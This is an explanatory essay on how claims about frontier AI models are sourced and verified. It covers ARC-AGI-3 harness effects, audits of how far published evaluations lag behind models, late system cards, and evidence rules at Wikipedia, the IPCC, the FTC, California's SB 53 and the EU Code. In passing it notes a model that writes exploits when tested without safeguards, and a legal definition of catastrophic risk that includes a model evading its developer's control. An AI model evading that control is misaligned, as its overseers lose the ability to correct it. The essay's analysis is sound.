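# Sourcing and verifiability standards for claims about frontier AI models

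## What a claim about a model says, and what can serve as its source

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, whether its developer has released it or runs it only in-house. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of these models. Other people make claims about how the models behave, such as that one of them can turn a software flaw into a working attack, or that it makes up fewer facts than its predecessor. Editors, civil servants and researchers commonly want a published source for every such claim, as they would for a claim about a drug or a bridge. To apply that rule, someone has to work out exactly what the claim is and what a source must contain to support it, and neither is obvious for a frontier model.

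Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Problems usually begin when people quote a score somewhere other than the page where the tester published it.

### The parts of a claim

A full claim about a test result has seven parts: the model and its version, the configuration (the settings the tester used), the task, the measure, the result, the date, and the inference someone draws from the result. People usually state only the model, the task and the result ("Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3") and leave the reader to guess the rest. Vincent Sunn Chen, an engineer who leads evaluation research at the company Snorkel AI, would also specify the exact saved state of the model, the time and computing power it may use, and the grading, which can itself vary from run to run (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of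 Astra's evaluation metrics*).

The sentence about Astra is worth examining because it is true. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On the same day, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of machine reasoning, published its own results for the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for the same model on the same set of tasks.

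The tasks are small video games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, can press a few keys or click, and gets no instructions, so the player has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. Both Astra scores come from the 55 "Semi-Private" games, which the foundation does not publish but has to send through the developers' servers when it tests their models.

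Astra's score of 62.7% reflects both how much of the games it finished and how few actions it used, so it is not the share of games solved. For each level, the foundation compares the number of actions a typical human player needed, *h*, with the number the model needed, *a*. The level score is (*h*/*a*)², with the ratio capped at 1.15. A model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1% for the level. Unfinished levels count as zero, later levels weigh more than early ones, and the total is the average over all games. A model that finished every level of every game but always needed twice as many actions as the human would score 25%. A score of 62.7% might come from a model that finishes every level with about 1.26 times the human's actions, or from one that plays most games well and gets stuck in the others.

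Two other measures are common in writing about frontier models, and both summarise performance across many tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single capability score. A model's time horizon, which the evaluation group METR estimates, is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

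What separates the two Astra scores is the configuration, and mostly one element of it, the harness: the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. The foundation's Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the developer designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record of the game when it grows long. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through before it answers, and obtained these scores on the Semi-Private games:

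| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores thus differ in effort setting as well as harness, since 62.7% was measured at max and 99.9% at high. Comparing both at max changes little (62.7% and 98.6%), but the mismatch shows how easily a short sentence can omit the conditions behind a score. Oddly, Astra's score in the Standard column was also lower at low effort than with no reasoning. ARC Prize's testing policy specifies a single run per evaluation, so the results can't show whether this dip is real or due to chance.

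The foundation did not always report two numbers. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* still described a planned official leaderboard without any harness, on the ground that a truly general system should not need task-specific help. OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Under the official set-up, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move, and its oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and condensing, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI's products run with these settings, so OpenAI considers a test without them a poor measure of what customers get. François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, partly conceded the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepted general settings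 open to every customer of the developer's API but ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark.

Which of Astra's scores is relevant depends on what the reader wants to know. The 99.9% is more useful to a company that wants to know how Astra performs with the memory features OpenAI built for it, while anyone comparing Astra with another developer's model under equal conditions needs the 62.7%. The short sentence misleads because it leaves out the configuration, and readers naturally assume it matches the one used for whatever number appears beside it.

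OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" with 99.9% and mentions the harness in a footnote. The neighbouring cell of the results table gives GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, but that score comes from the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. Astra scored 62.7% on the same harness, which is still an enormous jump. TNW, a technology news site, admitted that its own launch coverage had printed 99.9% against 7.8% without the caveat. The mistake is still easy to repeat from ARC Prize's own pages. In late November 2026, its *Results* page listed GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in the same column, while the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explain that a result may come from either harness.

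Leaving out the version or date causes the same kind of error. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. But it tested the model without production safeguards, and the version customers received at launch refuses to write such attacks. "Astra can write exploits" is therefore true of the tested version but mostly false of the launch version. The claim that Astra holds the record on ARC-AGI-3 was correct in September but outdated by late November, when the foundation's results page listed GPT-6.2 at 100%.

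A version that does not mislead would read: "On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort and with the Provider Adapter harness, scored 99.9% for action efficiency relative to humans on the Semi-Private games of ARC-AGI-3." This is too clumsy for a headline, and it still omits the seventh part, the inference, which was the subject of most of the argument about Astra.

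### Four things that "sourced" can mean

In the weakest sense, a claim is sourced if someone is on record making it. For example, OpenAI says that Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) is 4.2% on an internal benchmark, and a writer can accurately report that OpenAI says so. Evaluation Cards, a site that documents the evidence behind benchmark scores, advises policymakers to read a company's number as "a claim, not an audited fact".

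More demanding readers want to trace the evidence. From here on, a claim is verifiable if a reader can check it using only published material. The 4.2% figure falls well short of this standard. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that Astra's system card, the developer's own report on its tests and safeguards, gives almost no detail about the hallucination benchmark and omits even the number of test items. ARC Prize's results are much easier to verify because it publishes its testing software, the settings for each model, the costs, and replays of the models playing.

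The foundation withholds the Semi-Private games because developers could train on them if they were public, and a high score would then mean little. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier ARC benchmark, the foundation noticed that the model used the benchmark's private number code for colours, though the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC material. Withholding the games helps keep the score informative, but it also prevents outsiders from fully checking it.

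Reproduction is a further step, in which someone else runs the test again and gets about the same result. ARC Prize's own run contributes to this, whereas news sites that repeat the 99.9% figure do not, however respectable they are. OpenAI pointed to that run when Forlini asked about the score. TNW's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, published around the launch, fairly called ARC Prize's findings on Astra third-party verification, but an outside test verifies a model only in the configuration tested. Few others could repeat the test, because they would need the hidden games and, at ARC Prize's prices, between $17,000 and $50,000 for each run.

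Finally, "sourced" can mean that the source's evidence gives good reason to believe the claim in the scope stated. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reduce this check to asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. To judge the match, they look at whether the test covers the relevant cases, agrees with an established standard, measures the ability it is meant to measure, carries over to other settings, and takes account of the effects of its use.

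GPQA is a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which even experts with doctorates score only 65%. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions of this level in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that it can do so across specialised science needs more evidence, such as results from medicine or engineering and from open-ended questions. A high score gives little support to the claim that the model reasons at graduate level in general, although developers have made that claim based on such scores.

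ARC Prize was similarly cautious about its own result. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but the foundation declined to call the model an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation does not think they represent the open-endedness of the real world.

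A claim can satisfy one of these four senses and fail another. Anyone with access could reproduce a GPQA score to the decimal, but that would not help show that the model can reason generally. An evaluator who has read a developer's confidential files may have excellent grounds for a conclusion that no reader can verify. An editor who asks only whether a claim "has a source" has not specified which of these faults matters.

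### The kinds of source

Documents cited for claims about models differ mainly in who writes them, when they appear and who can check them.

| Source | Who writes it | How soon it appears | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card (also model card or model report) | The developer | Usually at the model's release | The developer; outsiders only where they can rerun a test on the released model |
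| Risk report, which argues how large the risks from a developer's models are | The developer | Periodically, on the developer's timetable | The developer and any reviewers it admits; readers only the unredacted parts |
| Third-party evaluation | An outside body, with or without the developer's cooperation | From release day to months later | The evaluator; readers as far as it publishes tasks, settings and records |
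| Preprint, a paper made public before peer review | Researchers, including those at the developers | When the authors choose, often months after the tests | Anyone, if the data are open and the model is still available |
| Peer-reviewed study | Researchers, after comments from referees | Often a year or more after the tests | Referees, who seldom rerun the tests; afterwards the same readers as for a preprint |
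| Press report with named sources | A journalist | Within hours or days | Anyone who can ask the named people or find the documents |
| Press report with unnamed sources | A journalist | Within hours or days, sometimes before any document exists | The journalist and the editors |

Ranking such a list with peer review at the top would be wrong for many claims. Forlini's report that OpenAI altered figures in its launch post relies on archived copies of the page, which any reader can look up, so it is easier to verify than the hallucination rate in the system card. A peer-reviewed study of a model that the developer has since withdrawn may be impossible to repeat.

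Third-party evaluations also need some care, because their terms vary. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI developers, which it discloses, and signs confidentiality agreements with them when necessary. It says that sponsors have no influence on its methods or timing, and it promises to publish within 30 days of a model's public release. An academic panel reviews the policy but not each result. These terms are reasonable. However, the policy also caps the cost of any Semi-Private run at $10,000, and all twelve Astra runs in the table above cost more, the cheapest $17,332. Nothing suggests that the scores are wrong, but a reader who relied on the published policy to learn how ARC Prize tested Astra would have been wrong about the cost limit.

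Frontier models make sourcing harder in three further ways. Independent studies tend to come out after the models they describe have successors, developers and evaluators redact some of the best evidence, and published scores change, sometimes within hours. These problems raise the question of whether a rule that demands a source for every claim can work. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that regulators who demand too much evidence before they act can make the evidence they need harder to gather. Writers who wait for a perfect source may face a similar problem.

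## How far published evaluations lag behind the models

A writer who wants an independent study of a new model usually has to wait for one. In 2026 two research teams measured how far published studies lag behind the models, one in capability and the other in calendar time. Both found a large gap that has grown. But the size of the capability gap depends heavily on guesses about when researchers ran their tests, and the second team's explanation for the delay is weaker than it looks.

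### The gap in capability

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited research that tests language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. They searched OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, for papers from 2022 to April 2026 with terms like "LLM" or "ChatGPT" and found 112,303 candidates. They then used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts for papers whose authors had tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result, which left 18,574 papers.

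For each paper, the audit compares the most capable model tested with the best model available to the public at the time of the test. It measures the gap on the ECI, a scale on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Across the 12,668 papers with usable scores, the median gap was 10.45 points. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over this period, so the median gap equals about ten months of progress.

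The gap also widens by 4.07 points with each year of publication, so the tested models improved only about two-thirds as fast as the frontier. This yearly rate describes the trend only roughly, because the median gap fell from 12.63 points for papers from 2023 to 2.21 for 2024, then rose to 14.01 for 2025 and 2026. In 2023, nearly every paper had a gap of either zero or 12.63, which is how far GPT-3.5 Turbo was below GPT-4.

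Part of the recent gap comes from very old models. In 983 papers from 2025 and 2026, the audit found nothing newer than the GPT-3.5 generation, and the median gap was 29.35 points. Only about a fifth of these papers named GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the others just said "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many models, which the audit counted as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gringras and Salahshoor checked this assumption on 189 papers whose full text identified the model. It overstated the gap in 119, gave the correct gap in 70, and never understated it. Correcting those papers left the overall median unchanged, but 1,897 papers in the sample have the same problem, and most of them can't be corrected.

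Test dates are a bigger source of uncertainty. Only 18.4% of the full texts say when the authors ran their tests. For the rest, the audit assumes 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that is later. An earlier assumed date means a weaker frontier to compare with, and so a smaller gap. The median changes a great deal with these assumptions:

| Assumption | Median gap (ECI points) |
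|---|---|
| Undated tests took place on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Undated tests took place 180 days earlier (the headline) | 10.45 |
| Undated tests took place 365 days earlier | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 papers that state a test date | 3.52 |
| Headline dating, without papers that mention a bare "ChatGPT" | 7.49 |
| Headline dating, with "ChatGPT" read as the best OpenAI model it then offered | 2.21 |

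Gringras and Salahshoor don't explain why the gap is only 3.52 points for papers with a known test date, but their figures suggest two causes. One is that the assumed delay of 180 days between testing and publication is too short. The 3.52-point gap is close to the 3.83 points found by assuming a full year. If undated papers also appeared about a year after their tests, the headline figure overstates how far behind the researchers were when they ran the tests.

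The other possible cause is that papers that state a test date differ from those that don't. 28% of medical papers state one, compared with 6% of coding papers. Papers on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which build most of the frontier models, have three to five times the odds of stating one. The full texts also come disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, and the gap was small in 2024. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that changing the assumed date also partly changes which papers they can score, so the rows can't be read as parts of a single gap. How much each cause contributes is unknown.

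The first row of the table is probably more useful than the headline figure to someone reading a paper on the day it comes out. Except for the few papers that state their test date, it compares the tested model with the best one available on publication day, so it requires little guessing about when the work was done. By this measure, the median gap is 14.84 points, or about fourteen months of progress at the frontier's pace.

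The study's two human coders agreed on a paper's main model in only 72% of the cases they compared. The registered plan required the researchers to stop and revise the coding scheme if agreement was that low, but they continued, and later replaced the coders' judgement with a mechanical rule of taking the most capable model. Taking the least capable one instead would raise the median to 14.01. The search also missed an estimated 40% of the relevant papers in the two topics where the researchers checked, though the missed papers were no closer to the frontier. The gap is still positive and growing on two other capability scales.

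An earlier version of the audit gave figures of 10.85 points and 5.53 points a year, and attributed about a quarter of the gap to peer review. The current version drops the peer-review estimate because comparing different papers can't isolate the effect of peer review. The audit also lags behind the models, since its corpus closes in April 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and the later GPT-6 Astra.

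### Old models, weak siblings and missing settings

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the problem into three components. The familiar one is temporal lag, in which a study tests a model that newer ones have already surpassed.

Tier lag arises when researchers test a weaker member of a model family although a stronger one is already available. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet and the more capable Claude 3 Opus on the same day, so a study of Sonnet alone was behind from the start. For the 4,014 papers where a stronger sibling was available, the median shortfall was 12.63 points. Because only these papers were counted, the shortfall has to be positive, and only its size is a finding. The median also equals the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which suggests that this one very common pair sets it. On another capability scale, the Artificial Analysis index, the median shortfall is zero. Cost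 is an obvious reason to test the cheaper sibling, but the audit doesn't measure it.

The remaining component is that many papers don't state how the model was configured. Among 524 full texts about models that can reason before they answer, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on. In abstracts, the figure was 2.2%. The omission is serious because a poor score may come from the setting rather than the model, as with Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist, VERSIO-AI, to get these details reported.

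Faster publication would bring readers more recent tests, but it would not help with a weak sibling or a missing setting.

### From one model to "AI"

This lag matters more because many papers generalize beyond the model they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models as a class (confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). They give the example of a clinician who reads in a procurement report that "LLMs fail at ECG interpretation", when the underlying study tested one model with one set of options.

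The audit adjusts its count upwards because the language model that coded the abstracts missed about a quarter of the claims of this kind that human coders found. The two human coders didn't fully agree either. Relying on only one of them would give 50.2% or 58.6%, so the data allow nothing more precise than "about half". The practice seems to be growing more common. In the hand-coded sample, the share rose from 42.4% of papers from 2022–2024 to 59.9% of those from 2025–2026.

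A general conclusion about "AI" is sometimes fair. The case for one is much stronger when a paper finds the same failure in a dozen frontier models than when it tests one cheap model, but the audit puts both papers in the same category. In 8.9% of the papers eligible for this test, the model was at least 12 points behind, the authors ran it with a basic set-up or left key settings unstated, and they drew a general conclusion without comparing the model with a human. If either the general conclusion or the missing human comparison is enough, rather than both, the share rises to 36.8%.

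Gringras and Salahshoor found no support for their registered hypothesis that papers reporting AI failures tend to test weaker models. Papers with negative conclusions were 0.29 points closer to the frontier than papers with positive ones, a difference well within chance. The expected pattern did appear among journal articles and among papers from 2024, but these were two of fourteen such tests, with no correction for multiple testing. An outdated model is therefore no sign that a paper is pessimistic about AI, and enthusiasts and sceptics have equal reason to check which models a paper tested.

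### Lag in medical research

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured evaluation lag, the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it. The paper used 11,628 records on language models in healthcare from PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, covering January 2023 to June 2026. It identified models by applying fixed text-matching rules to titles and abstracts. Many abstracts name no model, so it could measure the lag for only 5,775 records, about half. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters at the start of the period to 6.08 at the end, or from about four months to eighteen.

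Some of that increase would have happened even if researchers had never changed their habits, because a model family gets one quarter older every quarter once its developer stops updating it. If 60% of studies always test such a family and the other 40% test a family with a new release every quarter, mean lag grows by 0.6 quarters per quarter.

To separate this drift from changes in what researchers test, Bin Tareaf and colleagues wrote the mean lag in quarter *t* as a weighted sum over model families:

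*L*(*t*) = Σ *w*(*f*, *t*) × *ℓ*(*f*, *t*)

Here *w* is the share of records whose newest named model belongs to family *f*, and *ℓ* is the mean lag of those records. They then froze the shares at their 2023 values and let only the lags change. In this imaginary literature, where nobody moves on to newer families, lag grows by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reaches 10.92 quarters by mid-2026. Growth is slower than one quarter per quarter because developers were still updating some of the families popular in 2023. The real literature's lag grew by 0.329. The part of the drift that researchers avoided by moving to newer models is therefore

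1 − 0.329 / 0.753 ≈ 0.56

or about 56%, with a confidence interval from 50% to 65%. An offset of 100% would have kept the lag constant. Medical researchers do switch to newer models, then, but at little more than half the rate needed to keep up. As a check on the method, studies that named only discontinued families should age by one quarter per quarter, and the measured figure was 1.062.

The measure can understate the lag, because a study that names only "GPT-4" is counted as testing the newest GPT-4 release available at publication, even if it tested a much older one. If every study had instead used the first release of each family it named, the lag would have grown by 0.673 quarters per quarter, twice the measured rate.

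### Whether slow trials explain the lag

The usual explanation for lag, that careful work takes time, has mixed support in data from Bin Tareaf and colleagues. A randomised trial needs a protocol, approval, recruitment and follow-up before peer review starts, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues put the time from design to publication at one to two years. The median randomised trial named a model released seven quarters before publication, compared with one quarter for the median preprint. After adjustment for publication date, a comparison of medians gives an estimate that trials named models 4.62 quarters older than other empirical studies did. A comparison of means gives 1.57 quarters, which is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

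Bin Tareaf and colleagues nevertheless reject the explanation. They found that 62.1% of randomised trials had evaluated a discontinued model family, meaning one with no new release since the end of 2023, compared with 15.6% of preprints. Among studies of families still receiving updates, trials lagged other studies by only 0.02 quarters, with a confidence interval from half a quarter less to about half a quarter more. They conclude that rigorous studies lag because of the models their authors choose, which authors could change.

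That last comparison includes only 22 trials, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues accept that so small a group can't rule out some effect of slow research. A larger sample would not have helped much, though, because of how they measure lag. If a study names only GPT-4, they credit it with the newest GPT-4 release at publication. Two such studies published in the same quarter therefore have the same lag, even if one team ran its tests a month before publication and the other two years before. Half of the 22 trials named GPT-4, and a measure that can't distinguish slow studies from fast ones within a model family will show little difference between them.

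The 62.1% has a similar weakness. A team that chose ChatGPT when designing a trial in early 2023 was choosing a current model, but if the trial was published in 2025, it counts as an evaluation of a discontinued family. The data therefore can't show whether teams chose old models or chose new ones that became outdated during the trial, and a median of 21 months between release and publication is about what slow research would produce. Settling the question would require comparing each trial's model with those on the market when the trial began.

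Lag also appears to differ between journal articles and preprints, though the evidence doesn't show why. In Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, the median gap was 12.63 points for journal articles and 2.91 for papers on the preprint server arXiv. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 publications. The newest model in each was a median of 395 days old in journal articles and 56 days old in preprints. Iacono picked the 40 by hand, with help from a language model, to cover a wide range of subjects, so the figures describe only that collection. Three of its preprints, all posted on the same day in July 2026, were clear exceptions, with newest models about 455 to 722 days old. A writer who turns to preprints for more recent evidence still has to check which models they tested.

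### System cards that came late

Until outside researchers publish their own findings, the system card may be the only detailed evidence about a newly released model's safety. A delay of a few weeks in the card can therefore matter more than a delay of months in a journal.

Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported on 9 April in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, apparently contrary to its promises to the US government and at international summits. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one in August.

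Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, a week after Nolan and Kahn's article. In it, Google promised a fuller technical report only once per model family, after the 2.5 models became generally available. But people could already use the preview, which Google described in the card as its most advanced model for complex tasks. Critics found the card thin, according to Fortune, the business magazine that had published Nolan and Kahn's article. One critic worried that a single report per family would leave out specialised versions, which can behave quite differently from the original model. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short and drew similar criticism.

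In August a group of British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. The company told Fortune (2025) that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. This may well be true, since a company can test a model without publishing a report, and the testing may have been sound. But until the company published something, readers could not verify its account.

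These delays are hard to measure from the outside. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists each document by the date of its last update, so it doesn't show whether a card was ready on release day. Seven cards for different models in the Gemma family all carry the date 25 February 2025. Google's own copy of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card is dated 9 May 2025, while a copy on another website still has the earlier date of 16 April.

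The promises that critics cited in 2025 were voluntary, but California has since made part of what was promised a legal duty. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, developers must publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. In the European Union, companies that have signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI send a more detailed safety report to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. Developers still largely decide how much detail to publish, so they could release a model card as thin as the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro and still meet the deadline.

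### What an old result still supports

Iacono distinguishes a model's age from whether a claim is still current. "GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024" will be as true in ten years as it is now. "Language models score 68%" reports the same experiment, but it starts to go out of date as soon as a better model appears, even if the research contained no mistakes.

How soon a published finding goes out of date depends on the claim. Rankings and statements that AI cannot do something are especially likely to become outdated, because one new release can overturn them. Iacono gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, on which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% and its successor GPT-5 scored 74.9%. The two tests used different set-ups, so the better model doesn't account for the whole difference. Still, a claim based on the first score that AI fails at most such problems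 would have been wrong after the second. Findings about people, such as how far patients trust a chatbot's advice, tend to last longer, though a more capable or differently designed chatbot could change those too.

A wide gap does not mean that a paper's conclusion is false today, as Gringras and Salahshoor stress. They did not rerun any of the studies on newer models, and some of the old conclusions may well hold for those too. New tests could show which ones, but such tests are rare. Of Iacono's 40 publications, only three clearly repeated any of their work on a successor model.

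An older study is sometimes the better source. For a hospital that still runs GPT-4o, a careful 2024 trial of that model is more useful than a system card for a model the hospital doesn't use.

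## Rules that require a source for every claim

Several institutions have written rules about the evidence a claim needs. Some apply to people who write about a subject, such as Wikipedia's editors or the scientists who summarise climate research for governments, and others apply to companies that make claims about their own products. The rules differ on which claims need support, what counts as support, how to treat unpublished or very recent evidence, and what to do with unsupported claims.

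To see the differences, suppose a company called Halden released a model called Corvid 3 last Tuesday. In the system card, published the same day, Halden reports that the model failed in all 20 attempts to break into a simulated company network. News sites repeated this. On Thursday a security researcher wrote on her blog that Corvid 3 had broken into a similar network in two of ten attempts, using a harness she had built. Now somebody wants to publish the sentence "Corvid 3 cannot break into a company network without human help."

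Halden's test gives that sentence little support, even without the blog post. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it fails 20 times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is still 5% when *p* is 14%. By the usual statistical standard, then, 20 failures can't rule out a model that gets in about once in seven tries.

### The rules and whom they bind

Verifiability is one of Wikipedia's three core content policies, along with no original research and a neutral point of view. Under its April 2024 wording, editors may not add a fact that no reliable source has published, even if they are sure it is true. In 1999, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) adopted procedures for the scientists who write its reports. It had amended them seven times by October 2013, and this section describes that version (IPCC, 2013). The nearest equivalent for AI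 is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition.

For companies, the oldest of these rules comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In its policy statement on advertising, the FTC (1984) requires a firm to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before making it. The rule still applies, and Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026), a law firm's guide, tells advertisers to have support for their claims ready in advance.

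California's transparency law, SB 53, is in force, although President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). California's governor still signed two laws on independent audits of AI systems in September 2026, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. In November the state proposed more safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026).

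*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way for developers to meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers must meet those duties even if they choose not to sign the Code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later.

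### Which statements need support

Wikipedia comes closest to requiring a source for every claim. A reliable published source must exist for everything in an article, but editors have to cite it beside the text only for quotations, contentious statements about people who are alive or died recently, and anything that another editor has challenged or probably will. Many sentences in undisputed articles therefore have no citation. Editors can seldom omit citations in a contested article, because anyone who restores a challenged sentence has to cite a source even if the challenger was wrong, according to Wikipedia's page on verifiability challenges.

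The source must also state the claim explicitly. Under the ban on original research, an editor may not combine two sources to reach a conclusion that neither states. Even an editor who could cite both Halden's system card and the researcher's blog post could not write that Halden's test was too weak to reveal the danger until someone else had published that conclusion.

IPCC authors have much more freedom to draw conclusions. They should support their contributions with references "as far as possible", but their main task is to synthesise and assess the literature. They judge the strength of the evidence and how far the studies agree, then use standard terms to say how certain their findings are. They also have to record scientifically valid views that don't fit the consensus.

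The *International AI Safety Report* gives its writers similar latitude. Outside experts comment on early drafts. A later draft goes to senior researchers, reviewers from industry and civil society, and a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The industry reviewers for the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but the writers had the final say over the content.

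The FTC's rule covers every objective claim about a product, including claims an advertisement only implies. "Corvid 3 failed all 20 attempts" is literally true, but if customers could reasonably take it to mean that the model is harmless, Halden also needs evidence that it is harmless.

SB 53 regulates a much smaller set of statements. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, a frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

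- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A claim that Corvid 3 can't break into networks would probably fall under the ban if Halden made it while discussing large-scale cyberattacks, but even a very misleading claim about how often the model makes things up usually would not.

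The EU Code applies to a developer's risk assessment more than to individual sentences. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must identify the large-scale risks the model could pose, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. Halden could publish a careful sentence and still fall short of the Code if the assessment behind it was poor.

### What counts as a source

Wikipedia and the IPCC both prefer peer-reviewed work where it exists, but they differ on the sources that usually appear in the first weeks after a model's release. Wikipedia's editors may cite reputable newspapers and magazines, but they have to treat company websites, press releases and most blogs as self-published. They can still cite a company's own pages for claims about the company, provided the claims are not exceptional or unduly self-serving and do not concern third parties or unrelated events.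 There must also be no reason to doubt that the page is authentic, and the article must not rest mainly on such pages. Editors can cite a blog if its author is an established expert whose work in the field has appeared with independent publishers.

Under the IPCC's procedures, authors generally can't use newspapers or magazines for scientific information, and they can't use blogs, social media, broadcasts or personal communications at all. They can use industry reports if they check the reports' quality.

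The two rules therefore rank the evidence about Corvid 3 differently. A Wikipedia editor would prefer a newspaper article, might accept the blog if the researcher has the right record, and would treat the system card with caution. An IPCC author could use the system card after checking it, but not the newspaper article or the blog. Yet the blog contains the most important evidence, because a single genuine break-in disproves the claim that the model "cannot" do it, however many failures Halden recorded.

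Bengio and colleagues also use evidence from developers. In their summary of recent developments, they give "security analyses by AI companies" as the source for the finding that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyber operations. Readers can take the companies' interests into account, though the phrase doesn't identify them.

The FTC accepts both published and unpublished evidence. How much a firm needs depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and the amount that experts in the field consider reasonable. If an advertisement mentions a particular kind of support, such as "tests prove", the firm must have at least that. By these criteria, 20 attempts seem too few to support Halden's claim, because a false assurance about break-ins could do a lot of harm and further runs on a simulated network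 cost little by comparison.

SB 53 has no such list of factors. A developer that made a false statement has a defence if the statement was reasonable under the circumstances and made in good faith. Even a small test might be enough, depending on what else the company knew. If Halden had seen the model break in during other internal runs, the defence would be much harder to establish.

The EU Code draws on the widest range of evidence. Signatories test the model, search the web, review the literature, study records of past incidents and forecast trends. They should consider what software others may foreseeably build the model into, and how much computing power is available when it runs. Halden tested Corvid 3 in one set-up, but it should have anticipated additions like the researcher's harness. The Code also requires independent outsiders to evaluate the model. According to an encyclopedia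 article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory can avoid this only by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator.

### Unpublished and very recent evidence

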